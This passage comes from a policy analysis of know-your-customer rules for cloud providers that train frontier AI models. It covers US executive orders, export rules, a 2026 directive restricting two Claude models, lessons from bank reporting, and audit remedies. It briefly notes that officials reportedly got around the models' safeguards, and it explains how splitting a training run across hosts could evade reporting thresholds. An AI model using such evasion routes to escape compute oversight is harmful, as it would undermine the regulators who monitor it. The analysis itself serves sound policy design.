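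Successful interventions are especially easy to miss. If a cloud firm's engineers privately persuaded a lab to delay a model's release by a month, the lab would not want to publicize a dangerous result, and the cloud firm would not want to look like a controlling investor to a competition authority. A cloud firm that declined to sell an unsafe model would just leave it out of its catalogue.

Failures can stay hidden just as easily. An employee who reads a suspicious conversation and decides not to upset a large customer leaves at most an internal note. The known cases therefore don't show whether hosts are stricter or laxer than they appear.

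Suppose that hosts and labs have 100 disagreements over safety. They settle 90 quietly, and outsiders learn of two of those. The other ten become crises, and outsiders learn of eight. The public record then contains ten cases, eight of them crises. Someone who studied that record would conclude that most disagreements become crises, although only a tenth did.

The real number of decisions about customers must be far larger. Fried reports that Anthropic disclosed that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers who were breaking its policies or terms. Some outside experts believe that much of it came from distillation, in which a company queries a model a huge number of times to train its own. Even so, violations on that scale imply many choices about whom to warn, watch or suspend, and some of those customers presumably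 bought Claude through a cloud firm. Regular counts of how many customers each host suspended, how many models it delayed and how often it overruled its own safety staff would be better evidence than more well-known cases.

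## Know-your-customer proposals for cloud computing

Governments could impose know-your-customer (KYC) rules on cloud firms, requiring them, like banks, to verify their customers' identities, keep records and report certain activity. American officials and legislators have drafted several sets of KYC rules for cloud computing since 2021, but most never took effect. The main exception, which took effect on November 19, 2026, is meant to keep advanced computing away from Chinese companies. It does not require cloud firms to report when an American lab starts training a dangerous model.

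### Egan and Heim's scheme

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, worked out how such checks could cover AI labs. At the time, an American cloud firm had no duty to find out who a customer was before renting it thousands of AI chips. They proposed that the US Commerce Department impose one, in roughly these steps:

1. Officials set a threshold in total computing operations, starting at about the amount it took to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two leading models of 2023. They review it regularly, because better methods let a lab get the same abilities from less computing.
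2. The host adds up each customer's chip-hours and flags anyone who reaches, say, 50% and then 80% of the threshold.
3. Before a customer crosses the threshold, the host records its registration, directors and tax number. It also identifies everyone who controls the company or owns at least 25% of it, and checks the answers against government registers.
4. The customer explains in general terms what it wants the computing for and whether it rents any of it to others. The host watches for use that doesn't fit, such as signs of a training run from a customer who said it would only run finished models.
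5. The host reports customers who match a government list of "high-risk" features to a new unit in the Commerce Department.
6. The host keeps a record of each large customer it accepts or refuses, and cuts off anyone who crosses the threshold without passing the checks.

The high-risk features could include a place on a sanctions list, strong ties to a hostile country or money from an unclear source. Another is a request for far more computing than today's leading models needed. OpenAI and Anthropic would make such a request whenever they prepared to train a much larger model. The scheme would therefore improve safety mainly by giving officials advance notice of the biggest American training runs, though it would not tell them what the models could do.

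A host could do all this with its billing data and its customers' answers. Egan and Heim left out computing used to run finished models, and accepted that the scheme would miss small specialised models, some of which already raised concerns about chemical and biological weapons. Commerce could fine a host that broke the rules, and could also order a host to stop serving a customer. Employees who reported violations could earn a reward.

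### What Microsoft could gain

Microsoft called for KYC checks before Egan and Heim did, in its 2023 report *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, and its president, Brad Smith, repeated the idea in testimony to Congress. Egan and Heim considered this support useful and suggested that Microsoft could help persuade governments wary of regulation, such as Britain's.

Microsoft would find compliance fairly easy because it already meters chip-hours, and its sales staff already negotiate large orders and check that the customer can pay. A small cloud company would have to hire its first compliance staff. Microsoft's advantage would be minor at the high threshold Egan and Heim proposed, since few small companies could rent out enough chips to be affected. It would grow if officials lowered the threshold or extended the checks to every account.

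Influence over the details may have been worth more. Egan and Heim warned that the cloud firms would know far more about computing than their regulator, and advised officials to bring in outside experts to avoid regulatory capture, in which an industry steers the agency that supervises it. Two details mattered especially to Microsoft. OpenAI was its most important training customer, so Microsoft would have been reporting on its own partner. A duty to check customers also wouldn't have covered models that Microsoft trained for itself.

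This is a reason to look closely at whose computing a know-your-customer scheme leaves out, but it doesn't make the idea a bad one. The rule would have bound Microsoft too, and the company might have lost customers who wanted more privacy.

### Orders, proposals and a veto

The American effort began as a response to cyberattacks rather than AI. On January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term, Donald Trump signed an executive order on foreigners' use of rented American servers for such attacks. It directed the Commerce Department to write rules requiring cloud firms to verify the identity of foreign account holders.

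President Joe Biden extended the plan to AI with another executive order in October 2023. He told the Commerce Department to make cloud firms report when a foreign person used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. He also ordered companies to report the location and power of any cluster of AI chips capable of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at their top 16-bit speed. This would have covered clusters that Google or Microsoft kept for their own models as well as those they rented out.

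In January 2024 Commerce combined parts of both orders in a proposed rule with three main elements:

- **An identity programme.** Each provider of raw computing would determine which customers were foreign and record their names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses, and the same facts about their owners. It would also have to make sure that foreign resellers of its services did this.
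- **Training reports.** The provider would tell Commerce when it learned that a foreign customer was training a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks.
- **Special measures.** After an investigation, Commerce could forbid or restrict accounts held by a particular foreigner, or all accounts in a particular country. The US Treasury has a similar power over foreign banks.

The proposal covered services that let customers run software of their choice. Someone who only calls Claude through Bedrock can't do that, so the proposal probably didn't cover managed model services, even though people most often misuse the largest labs' models this way. It also would not have required reports on training by American customers, including the largest labs.

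California's vetoed SB 1047 came closer to Egan and Heim's scheme because it covered domestic customers. The operator of a large cluster would have had to check the identity of any customer who wanted enough computing to train a model above the bill's threshold, record the customer's business purpose, assess whether the customer intended to train such a model, and keep the records for seven years. The bill regulated large developers separately, so a cloud firm that trained its own model would have had duties as a developer too.

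### Export controls reach the cloud

Federal officials then turned to export controls. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers them, issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set worldwide licensing requirements for advanced chips and the weights of some AI models. A cloud firm could have broken the law by helping a customer who trained a model on its machines and then exported the weights illegally. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), hosts in that position were supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model.

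The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. BIS instead issued guidance that month warning hosts that they might need a licence to serve a Chinese company if they knew it was training a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Hosts therefore had reason to be careful about customers they already suspected, but no general duty to investigate the rest.

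BIS also had a problem of legal authority because it did not treat cloud computing services as exports, as CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) explains. A Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could still rent one in another country, because the chip never moved. The Remote Access Security Act would close this gap by letting BIS regulate remote access to controlled items as well as their export. The House took up the bill, H.R. 2683, on January 12, 2026, under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority, according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). It passed 369 to 22.

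The Senate has moved more slowly. Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced a version there in December 2025 (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). The think tank IAPS supports the idea but objects that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly (IAPS, *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*). The bill was still moving through Congress on July 30, 2026 (Freshfields, *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?*, 2026). If the Senate doesn't act before the new Congress convenes in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill.

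### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) without waiting for Congress. It is an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments. It regulates chips rather than cloud services. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to supply a lot of computing to a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A subsidiary elsewhere counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is in China. Sellers of chips and data centres must investigate their customers, including indirect owners.

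This is effectively a KYC duty. It would cover customers such as a Singapore company with a Chinese parent. The owner or operator of a data centre also needs a licence if the centre starts serving such a customer on a large scale after its chips arrive. Those that were already doing so have 90 days from November 19, or until February 17, 2027, to get one. Computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose what shoppers see, is exempt.

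"A lot" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At a realistic speed, that many chips would need about ten years to perform 10^26 operations, so the threshold is far stricter than those proposed for domestic safety rules. It also covers customers who only run finished models, because it counts the computing power available to them rather than the size of a training run.

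The rule is much less useful for overseeing American, British or French labs, because it does not require hosts to investigate what these labs are training. It also appears not to cover chips that stay in the United States, because they are not exported.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer's ultimate parent is American and the exporter files certain reports. This exemption may help the three largest hosts commercially, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft can equip data centres in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor can. It is defensible if American firms are less likely to divert chips to China, but it also makes labs in the five countries more dependent on those three hosts.

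### When Commerce restricted Claude

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to a lab's models instead of its chips. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Chow's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (2026), the department ordered Anthropic within days to keep foreign nationals from using them, after officials reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards. Anthropic took both models offline for everyone, ABC News reports in *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). In *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Brian Egan, a former State Department lawyer, calls the controls "unprecedented".

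It is unclear whether the directive placed any duty on the cloud firms that sold the models. The only known request to a host was Anthropic's to AWS, so apparently Anthropic received the order and AWS helped carry it out.

KYC checks on companies might not have prevented the shutdown. A host that followed all of Egan and Heim's proposals would know the owners and directors of a bank that used Claude, but not the nationality of each employee using the model. American export law can treat the release of technology to a foreigner as an export even if that person is in the United States. To obey a ban on foreign nationals without cutting off Americans, the seller would have to check individual users, which would be much more intrusive than checking a few large customers.

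The department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after reviewing the security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). The episode showed that the government can get a model withdrawn within days without a KYC scheme, since it needed to know only which lab had made the model.

In early December 2026 the American measures stood as follows.

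| Measure | What it would do or does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, January 2021 | Directs Commerce to write identity rules for foreign cloud customers | Survived Trump's January 2025 revocations; does not bind hosts without a rule |
| Executive order, October 2023 | Added reports on foreign training and large clusters | Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025 |
| Commerce's proposed rule, January 2024 | Identity programme, training reports, special measures | Biden's officials did not finish it; no final rule known since |
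| California's SB 1047 | Identity checks and shutdown powers for large clusters | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Worldwide licences for chips and some weights | Never enforced; BIS formally rescinded it on November 19, 2026 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Lets BIS regulate remote access to controlled items | Passed the House; still before Congress in the latest report, from July 2026 |
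| Directive on Claude, June 2026 | Barred foreign nationals from two models | Commerce lifted it on June 30, 2026 |
| BIS rule on remote access, November 2026 | Licences and customer checks for data centres that serve Chinese companies | In force; comments open until January 19, 2027 |

### One training run on three clouds

A KYC scheme for labs would need a threshold, and the most common proposal is 10^26 operations. Suppose that each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of an H100's top speed. The run then takes

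10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds.

Dividing the chip-seconds by the 86,400 seconds in a day gives about 2.9 million chip-days, or 29,000 chips running for 100 days. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the customer would pay about $140 million, and no host would overlook an order of that size.

However, the answer depends heavily on the chips' speed, which is a guess. The estimate by Heim and colleagues of 60,000 chips for 90 days comes to 5.4 million chip-days, which implies that each chip does only about half as much useful work as assumed above. A host that sees 2.9 million chip-days on a bill can't tell whether the customer has just reached 10^26 operations or is little more than halfway there. A cautious regulator would make hosts assume the higher speed, so that checks start earlier.

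If the customer uses one host at a steady rate, the 50% warning comes on day 50 and the 80% warning on day 80, so the host has weeks to complete its checks. If the customer instead spreads the same work evenly across Amazon, Google and Microsoft, each firm sees about 9,650 chips and a third of the run, or 3.3 × 10^25 operations. Neither warning goes off at any of them.

The customer can stay below a 50% warning threshold by splitting its computing among only three hosts. With a 20% threshold, it would need six. The lower threshold would make evasion harder but would also flag more ordinary customers. Egan and Heim expected few customers to fall in the middle, since most use very little computing and the leading labs use a huge amount. That was a reasonable assumption about training in 2023, but it is weaker now that a company may need 10,000 chips just to run a popular model after training.

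A training run is also hard to divide between distant data centres, because its chips have to exchange data constantly. But a lab that uses several hosts for ordinary commercial reasons may give each a different stage of training. A threshold that each host applies separately could then miss a large run, even if the lab wasn't trying to hide it.

A customer's total computing use can also overstate how much went into training its model. Egan and Heim note that a lab may use two to four times as much computing on the whole project as on the final training run, because it has to experiment first. A customer who uses 10^26 operations with a single host may therefore have produced a model that took only 2.5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25. A high total justifies asking the customer about it, but doesn't prove that the customer has trained a model above the threshold.

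The November rule deals with part of the splitting problem by counting data centres together if they share work and data as one system. Data centres owned by three separate companies would not ordinarily do this, so a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each company, 2,100 in total, without any host exceeding the limit.

### What banks have learned

Banks have had to report on their customers for half a century. Egan and Heim cite an estimate from LexisNexis Risk Solutions that fighting financial crime cost American financial institutions $40.7 billion in 2022, and institutions worldwide $274.1 billion. LexisNexis sells compliance products, so it benefits when the problem looks large. By comparison, the 2024 federal budget allotted only $229 million and 350 staff to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury office that receives the banks' reports.

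The early history of the Bank Secrecy Act suggests that a reporting duty has little effect without penalties. From 1972 to 1985, regulators did not enforce the Act's reporting rules, and banks largely ignored them. Then the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000, and both reports and evasion rose sharply. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so customers broke up their deposits to stay below that amount, a practice called structuring that Congress eventually made a crime.

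Penalties can also produce too many reports. A bank that fails to report a criminal may pay a large fine, while a bank that reports an innocent customer usually pays nothing. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, a 2011 paper by the economist Előd Takáts, uses a model to show that raising fines can make reports less informative, because banks start reporting almost everything. FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2023. In a 2018 survey of 19 banks by the Bank Policy Institute, the median bank heard back from law enforcement on roughly 4% of its reports. Such a low rate suggests that much of the work is wasted, although the institute represents large banks that want lighter rules, and a report that prompts no call may still help an investigator years later.

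Evidence on detection is no more encouraging. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze less than 1% of the criminal money that passes through the financial system. That figure leaves out crimes that the rules deter, and nobody knows how large the deterrent effect is.

How far these lessons apply depends on the scheme's design. Suppose a host checks a million accounts, 100 of which belong to dangerous customers, with a method that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The host will report 90 dangerous customers and almost 10,000 innocent ones, so fewer than one report in a hundred will be right. Commerce's 2024 proposal to identify every foreign account holder risked a similar problem. A scheme for customers who rent 29,000 chips would cover perhaps a few dozen companies, few enough for officials to examine each one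 properly.

Trade groups for cloud and hosting companies opposed the 2024 identity programme in public comments, mainly because they said it would be expensive, reduce privacy and risk driving foreign customers to foreign clouds. The last objection has some force. Egan and Heim themselves warned that if the United States acted alone, customers who value privacy might move to countries with looser rules. They recommended an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets common standards for banks and lists the countries that fail to meet them.

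Critics could add that serious criminals can get around identity checks. The group that Microsoft sued over stolen Azure keys used the accounts of real companies, which would have passed any check. Supporters can reply that a stolen key is much less useful for renting 29,000 chips for three months than for making forbidden images, because the account's owner would notice the bill. KYC is therefore much more promising for finding secret training runs than for stopping everyday misuse.

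Comments on the November rule are still coming in. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and on how the rule adds up linked data centres. The firm also calls some of BIS's claims about earlier arrangements with Chinese customers significant but contestable, which matters to cloud companies that served those customers when no rule plainly prohibited it.

### A competitor as record keeper

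A cloud firm that reported a customer would often be reporting a competitor, which is rarely true of a bank. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, Google would ask Anthropic what its next large order of chips was for. Google could learn from a truthful answer roughly when to expect a new model.

Hosts already have much of this information, since they see the labs' orders and, as the FTC's staff found, use them to plan. Pooling records to catch training runs split across hosts would reveal more. For example, if a shared system added up a lab's computing across three hosts and showed each host the total, Amazon might learn that it supplied 33% and its two competitors supplied the other 67%. With only two hosts, each could work out exactly how much computing the other sold to the lab.

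Egan and Heim suggest a technique called private set intersection, which lets two companies find the names that appear on both of their customer lists without revealing the rest. It would identify customers who use more than one host, but not how much computing each one buys. They also note that the Justice Department and the FTC have said well-designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats is unlikely to break antitrust law. That is only partly reassuring, because a competitor's sales to Anthropic are a commercial secret, unlike a list of malicious internet addresses. They therefore asked for official guidance.

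A host could also abuse its discretion to label customers "high-risk" by reporting a rival lab at the first excuse while overlooking the same facts about its partner. If legislators copied banking law closely, such abuse would be hard to detect. American banks may not tell customers that they have reported them, and they have broad protection from lawsuits over their reports. Secrecy makes sense when the customer may be laundering money and could flee, but a lab with thousands of employees can't flee. Under the same rules, a lab would never learn that its host had filed a misleading report and could not sue over it.

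A host has no customer to identify when it trains its own models. A literal KYC duty would make Google report a large Anthropic training run on Google's chips, but not its own Gemini run. Egan and Heim said it could be desirable for large technology companies to monitor their internal computing under the same scheme, but that officials would probably need new legal authority and more research.

### Remedies for the conflict

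| Remedy | What it would improve | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Reports straight to government | Hosts would not see one another's figures | Each host would still know what it supplies |
| Internal data barriers | Sales and model teams could not use compliance files | Outsiders would struggle to check them |
| Outside audits | Someone independent would test the reports and barriers | The auditor may depend on the host for work |
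| Equal duties for the firms' own data centres | A host could not exempt its own training runs | No customer or invoice would confirm the figures |

Reporting directly to government is the best way to detect training runs split across several hosts. Each host would send its figures for large customers to one agency, which would add them up and share nothing with the hosts. The lab would send its statement of purpose to the same agency rather than to a competitor's sales team. This would also avoid most of the antitrust problem, because the hosts would not exchange information with each other.

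The agency could also compare a lab's reported compute with its hosts' figures. If a lab reports a training run of 6 × 10^25 operations and its hosts' figures add up to 1.5 × 10^26, the hosts' total is two and a half times the lab's, which is normal once experiments are included. If the hosts' total were 4 × 10^26, the lab would need to explain the difference, although it might just have served customers on the same chips. A host that wanted to protect its partner lab would have to coordinate its false figures with the lab's, and if the lab used several hosts, the host could not be sure that the others would cooperate.

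This depends on a competent agency that can keep secrets, because the file would contain every leading lab's plans, which foreign spies and competitors would both want. The agency would also need enough staff to understand the figures. Commerce could build on existing work, since its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already keeps confidential commercial information from licence applications, and the November rule gives it experience of measuring computing. According to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury, which runs the banks' reporting system, and the National Security Council wrote and directed that rule.

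Internal barriers are still necessary because the staff who verify customers work inside the cloud firm. They should not report to anyone who sells cloud services or builds the firm's own models. But a barrier that exists only in company policy is weak, as Amazon's old rule on sellers' data showed. A host could log every time an employee opened a rival lab's file and let an outside auditor inspect the log. The auditor could also compare similar customers to see whether the host had reported its competitors more readily than its partners. The host should pay the auditor, but the agency should choose it, so that the auditor does not fear losing the host as a client.

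Equal reporting duties would do the most to remove the competitive distortion, and they would be easy to write into law. Whoever controlled the chips would have to report any training run above the threshold, wherever it took place. Biden's 2023 executive order included a version of this rule, a duty to disclose large computing clusters. State laws such as SB 53 already cover cloud firms as developers, but they do not give officials a separate measurement of computing use to compare with what the developer reports.

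Enforcing equal duties on cloud firms that train their own models would be harder. When Anthropic rents chips from Google, both companies have a reason to measure usage accurately, because Google wants full payment and Anthropic doesn't want to overpay. There is no such invoice when Google trains Gemini. Nvidia's sales records would partially check Microsoft's reports, since Microsoft buys many of its AI chips from Nvidia, but they would be less useful for Google and Amazon, which design their own. For those two, an auditor would have to rely on chip factory orders, data centre electricity use and direct inspection.
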